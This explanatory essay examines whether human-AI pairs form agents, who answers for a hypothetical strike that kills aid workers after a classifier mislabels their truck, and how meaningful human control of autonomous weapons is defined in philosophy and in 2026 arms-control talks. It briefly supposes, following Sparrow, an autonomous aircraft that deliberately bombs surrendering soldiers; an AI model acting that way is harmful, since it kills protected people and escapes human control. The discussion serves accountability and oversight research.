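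In a hypothetical case, an analyst has worked for ten years with a language-model assistant, and the two keep a shared file of plans, rules and lessons. One rule forbids recommending strikes near a certain market on Fridays. The analyst has forgotten why, and the assistant never had a reason of its own, but both follow it. This pair does well on the integration test, and its lasting internal structure makes it an integrated hybrid. Unlike the officer and the classifier, it also has a shared record that both members consult and correct.

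A group agent can in principle consist of just two members, but ten years of familiarity isn't enough to make a pair one. Whether the pair is a group agent depends on what happens when the human member retires. If her successor inherits the file and pursues the same plans for the same ends, the aims belonged to the arrangement, just as a small law firm's aims can outlast the partner who founded it. If the aims leave with her, the file was part of her equipment or, if the thesis of extended cognition is true, part of her mind.

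The best candidate for a joint agent is a large military staff, with perhaps a hundred people and a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). It has standing orders, a planning cycle and a log of decisions. People rotate every two years and the software changes every few months. If the staff keeps pursuing the same campaign plan despite these changes, and adjusts when the plan fails, outsiders have the same reasons to treat it as an agent as they have with a company. Philosophers have started to discuss such groups. The programme of the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* included a talk on whether a group agent made up of people and AI can be to blame for something.

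Having many members does not by itself make the staff an agent. The article in Philosophies contrasts hybrid agents with a stock-trading system in which several AIs share information but operate independently, without a unified goal. Solé and colleagues draw a caution from biology, where separate units have sometimes merged into a larger individual, as when single cells formed multicellular organisms. Such mergers need mechanisms that align the units' interests and suppress conflict between them, and close coupling between people and machines does not by itself provide these mechanisms.

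A staff using typewriters and card indexes could have met the test for agency in 1944. If a staff is an agent, its procedures make it one, and "hybrid" describes only the people and machines that now carry them out. The most convincing example of hybrid agency therefore depends very little on the combination of human and machine intelligence that the term is supposed to describe.

### Agents made of agents

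The officers on such a staff remain agents when the staff becomes one, unlike the cells of a body, which have no aims of their own. Jan Kulveit, whose research group works on the mathematics of systems that contain both humans and AIs (Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, 2024), calls this arrangement hierarchical agency. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a dialogue with the language model Claude, describes a "superagent" as consisting of "subagents", where it is useful to think of both layers as agents. A corporation qualifies, but a random crowd does not, because it is easier to predict from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds. A superagent can also be far less capable than any of its subagents, as a university's tea society might be even if it has a few aims of its own.

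Kulveit thinks researchers lack a good mathematical formalism for such systems. The causal test can find many agents in a detailed model of the staff and one in a coarse model, but it doesn't explain how the two layers affect each other. A commander would want to know, for example, whether giving each AI agent a narrower goal would make the staff as a whole pursue its plan more faithfully or less.

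In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that merging several agents into one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities is too rigid and rewards members for misreporting what they want. He suggests thinking of larger agents as looser coalitions. The members keep their own aims but decide by procedures that give them no reason to lie, such as prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for actions and votes for values.

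Coalitional agency can accommodate the impossibility results about combining beliefs and aims, because a coalition need not be a standard reasoner. It still needs some consistency. If different factions won the auction on different days, a staff might order a bridge destroyed on Monday and rebuilt on Tuesday, and its behavior would be hard to predict from any set of aims. How much consistency is enough is an open question, and Ngo's proposal is a sketch without proofs.

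It is also hard to get members to report honestly when they differ in both beliefs and tastes. Payments between members, as in an auction, are a common solution, but they work only if every member has something to gain or lose. AI agents that pursue separate objectives with limited computing time might meet that condition. A classifier that labels images has nothing to gain or lose, so the officer would be the only member of a coalition with it.

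## Responsibility: who answers for what the pair does

Suppose the officer approves an attack on the vehicle beside the warehouse, and the attack kills two aid workers. The classifier had labelled the vehicle a "military truck" with a probability of 0.87. The label was right in a sense, because the vehicle was an old army truck, but an aid agency now owned it. The officer knew the agency drove such trucks. The army's procurement office knew from a trial that the classifier could not distinguish the agency's trucks from those in military service, but nobody had told her. Her commander had ordered her to decide within two minutes.

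The workers' families may want an explanation, compensation, punishment, and a promise that somebody will prevent another attack like it. Different people may owe them these things. A state can pay for a harm that was nobody's fault, and a person can deserve blame without having committed a crime. If the officer and the classifier do not together form an agent, the people around them have to answer for the attack. Some philosophers argue that when machines learn, there may be nobody who can answer for such an attack.

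### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that an operator who uses a machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If a man burns down his house with a candle he was using normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and the 20 minutes that radio signals take to arrive. Society then bears the loss, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

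Learning undermines this rule because no manual can list behaviour that the machine will acquire later. In one of his cases, lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower leave an executive waiting for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, even if it could prove that waiting times would eventually approach the minimum. The error is not a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

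Set out step by step, the argument is this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. With some learning machines, no person has enough control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harms these machines cause.

Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), long before he wrote about minotaurs. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would be too great a burden. Its programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine has since learned to make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander did not control the choice, so it would be unfair to blame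 her.

Sparrow argues that holding the machine itself responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, which requires that it be able to suffer. Its suffering would have to matter so much that people would feel they had wronged it by punishing it if it turned out to be innocent. An army that owned such machines would have to mourn them like soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending them. He expects military robots to remain for a long time in the position of child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but cannot bear full blame themselves.

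He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because respect for an enemy requires that somebody take responsibility for killing him. But he accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is at fault. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, so a few such deaths would not rule a weapon out.

### Testing control and foresight

People often blame someone for a harm she did not foresee. A driver who never thought about ice on the road is still at fault if she should have. The first premise is plausible only if "could foresee" includes what a careful person would have found out.

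Whether a harm is foreseeable also depends on how one describes it. Suppose the classifier gives each of 100 vehicles a 0.87 probability of being a military truck. If it is calibrated, about 13 will not be military trucks, and if its errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are is less than one in a million. The officer cannot tell which labels are wrong, but a commander who orders attacks on every vehicle with that score can be practically certain that some attacks will be mistakes. The second premise therefore fails for software that the army has tested and frozen. It is more plausible for software that keeps learning in the field, because the tests were run on an earlier version.

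The argument also depends on the premise that commanders lack control, which Himmelreich (2019) denies in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. A commander who leaves a weapon in storage prevents whatever harm it would have done, even if she could not have predicted that harm.

Sparrow accepts that a commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. He thinks autonomous weapons differ because they choose their targets, though he admits the nature of this choice remains "somewhat mysterious". But another agent's choice does not always cancel the responsibility of the person who made it possible. A general who sends troops he knows to be undisciplined into a village shares the blame for what they choose to do there. The same should hold for a general who sends in a machine he knows to be unpredictable.

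### Answering for the decision to deploy

Wood replied to the gap argument in 2023, and in 2024 he argued that in almost all cases a human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), he adds that people can use autonomous systems to extend their will, and so keep control and responsibility.

He is right about the decision itself, but "everything that follows" is too broad. Suppose a commander tests a launcher thoroughly and restricts it to empty desert, but an enemy corrupts its software in a way no inspection could have detected. She should have to explain her decision, but she does not deserve blame for the resulting deaths. *Meaningful human command* (2023) makes a similar exception for people who were coerced or could not have foreseen the outcome. It also proposes that commanders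 prepare to be accountable by working with a system in development, simulations, exercises and trials until they know how it behaves. A commander who skipped the exercises could not then excuse herself by saying the machine surprised her.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The victims' families would then have somebody to question, and that person might resign. But accepting responsibility cannot make that person guilty, just as a man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of his brother's crime.

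Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally liable for crimes by her forces if she knew of them or "should have known". But as *A Weapon is No Subordinate* points out, the doctrine assumes that superior and subordinate are both people. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes two resulting gaps: an autonomous weapon can carry out an attack but cannot form criminal intent, and a commander who authorised it earlier can deny that she knew what it would do. If no subordinate committed a crime, there was no crime for her to prevent. Prosecutors could still charge her over her own order, but they would have to prove her own state of mind.

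### Intent and recklessness

Walker-Munro and Assaad explain that proving criminal intent usually means showing that a person intended her conduct and either intended the result or knew that it would occur. Civil liability generally requires only that she owed a duty, breached it and caused harm. They add three questions about blame: whether she knew the facts, had suitable alternatives, and was free to choose among them.

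A machine can affect all three. If its display is nonsense, she does not know the facts. If it presents the situation so that only one option looks possible, they ask whether the machine has in effect already decided. In another of their hypothetical cases, a ship's automated defences correctly assess an approaching aircraft as harmless, but the captain believes it is attacking and shoots down an allied plane. He had the right information in front of him and could have waited, so his excuse is weaker than that of someone whose machine misled her.

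They say little about recklessness, which matters more for the officer. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, calls an action reckless if a person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and negligent if she does not consider the probable harm. Courts usually also require the risk to be unjustified. The officer meant to destroy a military truck, so she did not intend to kill aid workers. If she remembered the aid agency and approved the attack anyway, she may have been reckless. If she never thought of the agency, she was at most negligent.

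Whether the figure of 0.87 is high enough depends on the circumstances. A one-in-eight chance of error is hard to justify if a radio call to the agency would have removed it, and easier to justify if the vehicle seems about to fire on a patrol. Even a reckless officer might escape conviction at the International Criminal Court, whose general rule requires intent and knowledge. The officer would still deserve moral blame, so the gap in responsibility would be only a legal one.

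### Spreading responsibility and paying without blame

Walker-Munro and Assaad want to avoid much of the search for a guilty mind by borrowing from Australian road freight law. Under that law, everyone who handles a shipment has a duty to ensure safety as far as is reasonably practicable, and after an accident investigators examine the whole chain. For a human-machine team, the chain would run from designers and manufacturers through testers and buyers to the people who deploy the system. Nobody would have to establish whether the human or the machine "made" the decision, and several people could each be fully responsible for the same harm.

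This suits the officer's case well, because investigators would soon reach the procurement office and its unreported trial. It has two weaknesses. First, if everyone took reasonable precautions and the strike still killed civilians, nobody breached a duty. Second, Walker-Munro and Assaad say that a pilot who bombs a target without checking it visually should bear some of the punishment for relying on the machine. That is fair if he could have looked, but not if the army built his aircraft to attack from beyond visual range, because he would then be blamed for its design.

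Investigators may also be unable to learn what happened because the software is opaque or its details are secret. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single concept of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A division like this is useful because disclosure can remedy secrecy but not a lack of control, which requires changing the weapon or how it is used.

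States can answer for harm even when no individual is at fault. An army is an organ of its state, so international law attributes the army's conduct to the state, whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would be responsible for the harm done by their autonomous weapons. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that responsibility between states does not require a government to show its record of the decision to parliament or the public. The families might receive a payment and never learn about the trial. That would not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

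Others reply that war already contains accountability gaps, since soldiers make honest mistakes for which nobody is held accountable. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks AI created the problem, but a poor reason to accept more deaths from such mistakes. Marta Bo, responding to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons, disputes that accountability gaps for mistakes in war are inevitable, with or without AI.

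### Can the institution or the pair answer?

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but no court convicted anyone. Philip Pettit uses the disaster to argue that the company itself should have answered for it. He and Christian List hold that a group agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls what its members do in its name.

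An army could meet these conditions, which might matter in a case like the strike. The officer knew about the agency's trucks and the procurement office knew about the classifier's weakness, but only someone who knew both could have seen the danger. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld convictions of the Bank of New England partly on the ground that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. By that reasoning, the army knew enough to stop the attack. If nobody had the job of passing on trial results, the army might have no excuse even though everyone in it had a good one.

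An organisation can admit what it did, explain it, compensate the families and change its procedures. That is most of what the families could ask of it, even if, as some philosophers object, it cannot feel guilt. Punishing the army is harder, because taxpayers would fund any fine, and a fine from its own government would only move money between public accounts. An open inquiry or a ban on using the classifier would put more pressure on the people who run the army.

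None of this applies to the officer and the classifier. They have no shared bank account or reputation, and nothing else they could lose as a pair. Imprisoning the officer punishes only her. Deleting her copy of the software leaves every other copy running, and separating the two only reassigns her. Excusing the pair makes no more sense than punishing it, because every possible excuse belongs to the officer. The two-minute limit put pressure on her, not on the software, and whether ignorance is an excuse depends on what she could have known.

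According to *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, by Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, most accounts of collective responsibility require all members to identify with the group, intend the outcome as a group, and contribute to it. A classifier meets only the last condition. These conditions may be too strict even for human groups, since many clerks in a company guilty of fraud never intended it. Lyreskog and colleagues recommend asking instead what people in the network owe one another from now on.

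That question helps with prevention, and the answer here is that the procurement office owes officers its trial results. It helps the dead workers' families less. Lyreskog and colleagues say that blame is neither necessary nor sufficient for building good relationships within a network, but the families are outside the network and are asking about an attack that has already happened.

Declaring the pair responsible could also shield the people in it from blame. A general who says "the human-machine team made an error" can avoid saying who knew about the trial. Holding the pair responsible need not excuse its members, since a company and its accountant can both be guilty of the same fraud. List would allow autonomous machines in high-stakes settings only if their designers had made them capable of moral agency, or if some arrangement transferred liability to someone who could bear it. Today's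 classifiers can meet only the second condition, and only if a person or an institution has agreed to accept liability.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also be blamed for a failure that was only slightly their fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human takes the blame and protects the technological system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the passengers.

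One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. A similar valve had stuck at another plant 18 months earlier, but the manufacturer had not passed on the lesson. The presidential commission listed poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room among the causes, but it called the operators' actions the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident.

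An operator can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone. Devitt discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. The software kept changing its classification of her and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, although research going back to the Second World War shows that people who only monitor become inattentive. The operator was using her phone and could probably have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. Devitt writes that a judge found her solely liable, but no trial took place. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She was the only one criminally punished, although other people had made the system less safe.

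Devitt's military example is the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. She objects that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems that led to it. The case is less clear, because the military disciplined a general as well as the aircrew.

Devitt's wider concern is that badly designed teams can harm their own members. Armed forces tend to attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost their judgement. She adds "cooked apples", decent people whose working conditions leave them little room to act on their own judgement. Others may blame them unfairly, or they may blame themselves. The risk of self-blame is greatest for an operator who watches a target for so long that she feels she knows him. In a 2019 air force study, about 6 per cent of remote pilots had post-traumatic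 stress disorder. Devitt stresses that most do their jobs without such harm, and the figure concerns remote flying rather than AI.

She proposes treating these dangers as a matter of workplace safety, since demanding jobs that give workers little control are known to cause strain. Researchers would also ask operators when they felt responsible, free to use their own judgement, and able to decide. The answers could reveal a bad design before anyone dies, though operators may feel free even while a misleading display steers their decisions. Another suggestion is to use AI to limit how much disturbing footage each operator sees. This might spare operators distress, but it could also remove the image of an aid worker that would have made them stop.

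### Who answers for the strike

Comparing a second case makes the differences between the views clearer. Suppose a launcher that keeps learning in the field selects the aid agency's truck as a target on its own, after passing every test and while staying within the limits its commander set.

| View | The officer approves the strike | The learning launcher strikes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The officer, if the manual told her what the label meant | Nobody, and society bears the cost |
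| Sparrow | The officer, though he would also ask who answers for the label | Nobody, if the launcher really chose its target |
| Wood | The people who decided to deploy the classifier and to attack | The commander, for deploying it and for what followed |
| Chain of responsibility | Everyone who neglected a reasonable precaution | The same, so perhaps nobody |
| Liability without blame | The state, for compensation | The state, for compensation |
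| The army as an agent | The army, for not joining what its members knew | The army, for using a weapon that keeps changing |
| The pair as an agent | The pair, which has no means of answering | The launcher and its commander, with the same problem |

In the first case, the officer should answer for failing to act on what she knew about the agency's trucks, though two minutes gave her little chance to check. Her commander should answer for the time limit and for letting a label that describes a vehicle's appearance be treated as a judgement about its use. The procurement office bears the most blame, since a single message could have prevented the deaths. The company that built the classifier bears little blame if it had disclosed the limitation. The state owes the families compensation and a full account. These parties bear all the responsibility between them, so none is left for the pair.

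In the second case, nobody may deserve blame for the two deaths. The state can still pay compensation, explain what happened and withdraw the launcher. Whether such a weapon breaks Sparrow's rule depends on how often nobody deserves blame for the deaths it causes. An army can find that out only if it records who answered for each wrongful attack.

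## Meaningful human control: the concept and its place in law

If a launcher passes every test and then kills two aid workers on its own, perhaps nobody deserves blame. One way to prevent such deaths is to forbid weapons that people do not control well enough to be responsible for what the weapons do. Campaigners, philosophers and many governments call the necessary control "meaningful human control", meaning enough control over a weapon or an attack to preserve human judgement and responsibility. They disagree about how much control is enough and who must have it.

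### From a campaign paper to four elements

Article 36, a campaign group on weapons law, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. The UK government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what it meant by control, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "individual" matters because a general could make a human decision about force by approving a month of operations, and autonomous weapons could then make hundreds of attacks that nobody considered one at a time.

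Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from two cases that they expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding what is happening. To rule out both, they listed four elements of meaningful control:

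1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, how the technology works and the context in which she is using it.
3. A person makes a timely judgement to start the attack, and someone can intervene in time.
4. People are accountable for the result to a certain standard.

The officer who approved the strike on the aid agency's truck was in the loop, but she could not predict the classifier's mistake because she did not have the trial results, and she had only two minutes to make a judgement.

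The list gives an army a good idea of what to provide, but it does not explain why these elements add up to control, or whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. Answering those questions requires a theory of what control is.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls her action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella from a stand controls what she does if she would put it back on learning that it was someone else's. She lacks control if a hypnotist has made her take it and she would take it whatever she learned.

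Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process beyond the person's head to the whole arrangement of people, software, devices and institutions that produces an outcome. They proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over it:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the outcome.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do. She also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

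An army could test for tracking by changing a morally important fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. Suppose testers show the officer and the classifier 100 scenes with an army truck that is a lawful target, and then the same scenes with an identical truck that belongs to an aid agency. If together they approve 95 attacks in the first set and 93 in the second, the system barely responds to who owns the truck, which is the most important fact in the scene. An army that ran only the first set would record a 95 per cent success rate and miss this failure. This test resembles the causal test for agency, except that the relevant reasons are moral and the system need not have aims of its own.

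Both conditions can fail with a person in the loop. The classifier responds to a truck's shape, not its owner. The officer knows about the aid agency and could supply the missing information, but the two-minute limit keeps her from checking. Tracking therefore fails, because the system attacks whether or not the truck is a lawful target.

Tracing would also fail if the case were slightly different. Suppose the procurement staff who ran the trial believe the army will use the classifier only to sort archived video. They understand its weakness but have no reason to think they will answer for an attack. The officer and her commander know they will answer for attacks but do not know about the weakness. Tracing fails because nobody meets both halves of its condition.

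Both conditions might also hold with nobody in the loop. Suppose the army lets the gun that defends a base against rockets fire without an operator's approval. It fires only at objects with a rocket's path and speed, and it stops whenever a friendly aircraft enters the area or the feed that reports aircraft fails. The commander has taken part in the trials, knows how the gun fails, decides when to switch it on, and accepts that she will answer for what it does. The few relevant moral reasons are that rockets should be stopped, aircraft should not be hit, and falling debris should not endanger people nearby. If the gun's design and the limits the commander sets take account of all of these reasons, the system tracks them better than a tired operator would.

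Tracking is harder to achieve if the gun fires at tanks instead of rockets. A tank crew may climb out with their hands up, which is a decisive reason not to fire that never arises with a rocket. A gun that can detect tanks but not surrender fails the tracking condition even in an empty desert.

The theory therefore distinguishes human control of a system from control by the person working with it, which talk of a "human in the loop" conflates. A system may be under meaningful human control because of what a designer and a commander did months earlier, even though the officer who works with it controls almost nothing. A finding that the system as a whole is under human control thus does not show whether the human in a human-machine pair has real control.

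It is also unclear whose reasons the system should track. The officer may want a road blocked while the logistics staff want it open, and both may have good moral grounds. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) proposed arranging reasons by how close they are to the action, from a driver's intention to turn left to society's interest in safe roads. That helps engineers see which reasons a design serves, but someone still has to decide which should take priority.

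The phrase "in a position to understand" is also a problem. If the procurement staff could have found out with one telephone call how the army would use the classifier, they were arguably in a position to understand their role, and tracing holds. A system could then count as under control even though they negligently failed to ask. That result seems right for assigning blame after the attack but wrong for preventing it.

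### Attempts to make the theory usable

*Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) turns the theory into four properties that engineers can aim for. Its examples are automated vehicles and hiring software, but the properties also apply to targeting.

| Property | What it would require for the officer and the classifier |
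|---|---|
| People define in advance the morally loaded situations in which the system may operate | No use on roads that aid agencies share with the army |
| People and AI have compatible representations of the situation | A label that the officer cannot mistake for a judgement about lawfulness |
| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | More than two minutes, or less of the blame |
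| There are explicit links between the AI's actions and people who know that they are responsible | A record of who set the classifier's threshold and who accepted the trial results |

The requirement for compatible representations would probably have done the most to prevent the strike, because the officer had to make a legal judgement from a label that described only the truck's appearance.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, started from teams instead of a theory of responsibility. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, they define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as physical safety or privacy. They call control meaningful if people make all such decisions, with enough time and information to do so, and machines make none. Machines may still carry out moral decisions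 that people made earlier.

They admit that the line between making a decision and carrying one out is blurred, and give three naval examples. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that the crew made at launch. A smart mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship has a less precise instruction. An uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has much freedom to interpret its orders. They say that experts have to judge where the machine starts deciding.

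A bigger problem is that the definition also excludes any autonomous behaviour by the machine that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would forbid the classifier, because its labels are meant to influence the officer's decision. The definition needs to distinguish between informing a decision and steering it, and the difference depends on how the officer uses the label.

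Van Diggelen and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, and real-time control, which they exercise when it does. Prior control gives people time to think but relies on older information, while real-time control lets them use the latest information but may give them only seconds. Suppose a commander rules on Monday that all trucks of a certain model are targets, and the army sells ten of them to an aid agency on Wednesday. More careful thought on Monday would not have helped. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for last-minute corrections. They therefore treat meaningful control as something that several people achieve over time, as the Delft theory does.

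### Vagueness, older weapons and better machines

Critics say the term is too vague to be law. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a ban on weapons without meaningful human control would be open to several interpretations, and that a badly defined ban could unreasonably restrict the states that obeyed it. Supporters can answer that the law of armed conflict already relies on general standards. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and neither word has a numerical threshold. Article 36 likewise offered its phrase as a framework for states to fill in by negotiation.

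The comparison is fair, but decades of military manuals, legal commentary and trials have clarified what those older standards mean, and "meaningful" has had far less clarification. Roff and Moyes's list and the test for tracking would help, and states could write either into a rule. Vagueness is also a poor reason to prefer "appropriate", the word the United States uses, because that word is at least as vague.

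A second objection is that many accepted weapons would fail the standard. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that any definition should start from how people use weapons now. Artillery crews often cannot see what they hit, and no one can call back a shell. According to Mother Jones (2026), many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. At talks in Geneva, Singapore's delegate made a similar point about a proposed text that would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate said that nobody could intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds, and that constant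 control contradicts the notion of autonomy.

This defeats a standard that requires a human to control the weapon until impact. It counts less against one that applies to the attack as a whole. The artillery crew, the drone's operator and the air defence commander can each know roughly what the weapon will hit, and decide on that basis whether to use it. Some older weapons may still fail this standard, but that does not make it absurd. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines because a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, although several European states have recently left the treaty.

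The most serious objection to requiring human control is that it may lead to more deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they would not act out of fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves. Russia has made the related claim in Geneva that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. If, for example, attacks that a person approves hit the wrong target 4 times in 100, and a machine alone would do so 2 times in 100, requiring approval would mean 2 more attacks on the wrong target in every 100.

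The objection is strong against a rule that a person must approve every attack, but weaker against the Delft theory of meaningful control. Under that theory, a machine's accuracy counts in its favour, because a machine that is more reliable at distinguishing civilians from soldiers is better at tracking an important moral reason. Someone would still have to understand the machine and answer for it, but that need not slow it down.

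Error rates also don't measure how often the weapon attacks. If the machine makes 500 attacks in the time people would have approved 100, its 2% error rate produces 10 wrongful attacks, while their 4% rate produces 4. There is little public evidence for either rate. Anews notes that published information does not always show how far people were involved in particular attacks, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare people's records with machines'.

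Some people hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human would, which means accepting that the rule could lead to more deaths.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive was last updated in 2023, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (May 2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point. It requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. It also calls for realistic testing and legal review, and requires senior officials to approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

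"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In the Lieber Institute's example, a system defending against a heavy drone attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) over a crowded city. This flexibility is sensible, but the word sets no minimum level of human input. "Judgment over the use of force" is also easier to satisfy than control over an attack. A commander who decides to let a weapon operate for a week has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if she has no say in any of the attacks that follow.

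The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith depends on the commander's honesty. If she sincerely but wrongly believed that a classifier could recognise aid agencies' trucks, she would have acted in good faith while the system tracked none of the reasons that mattered. The wording leaves each army to decide questions such as whether "care" would have obliged her to look at the trial results.

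The directive is also departmental policy, so the department can revise it without outside approval. Its wording has nonetheless spread beyond the Pentagon. When the AI company Anthropic sought contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use". The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred instead to existing policy on human control.

### The Red Cross position

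The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and also those that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of a mine in the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might use them and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

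It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank rarely changes its status, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning is a military objective by use and may no longer be one by the time the weapon strikes.

The aid agency's truck poses the opposite problem from the bus, because it looks military but has become civilian. A launcher limited to objects that are military by nature would still attack the truck if it identified those objects by appearance. The rule would protect the truck only if the army left trucks off the list of permitted targets, or if the launcher had some other way to determine who owned them.

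The ICRC has also narrowed what it means by control. Its delegate told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This avoids Singapore's objection, because an air defence commander can limit where and when the system fires without intervening once it is running. The ICRC's position is also close to tracking, but it requires that a user be able to foresee the effects, so the user cannot rely on good design alone.

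### The text of 4 September 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted guiding principles in 2019, which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reproduces. Under these principles, human responsibility "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but they do not include the phrase "meaningful human control".

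From 2024 the group worked on elements for a possible agreement. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether people must always control a weapon directly while it selects and attacks a target, or could sometimes exercise that control beforehand, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The draft that states discussed in March 2026 required "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported.

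The group changed that phrase in its last week of talks, and the key words in the final text are "control and human judgement". "Human" plainly described both judgement and control in the old order but now describes only judgement, so readers may disagree about whether control must be human too.

Delegates responded differently to the change in wording. Israel welcomed it because it thought people might read the earlier phrase as a demand for continuous control. It said that people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. The UK argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the draft at that time made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that a reference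 to indirect control would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

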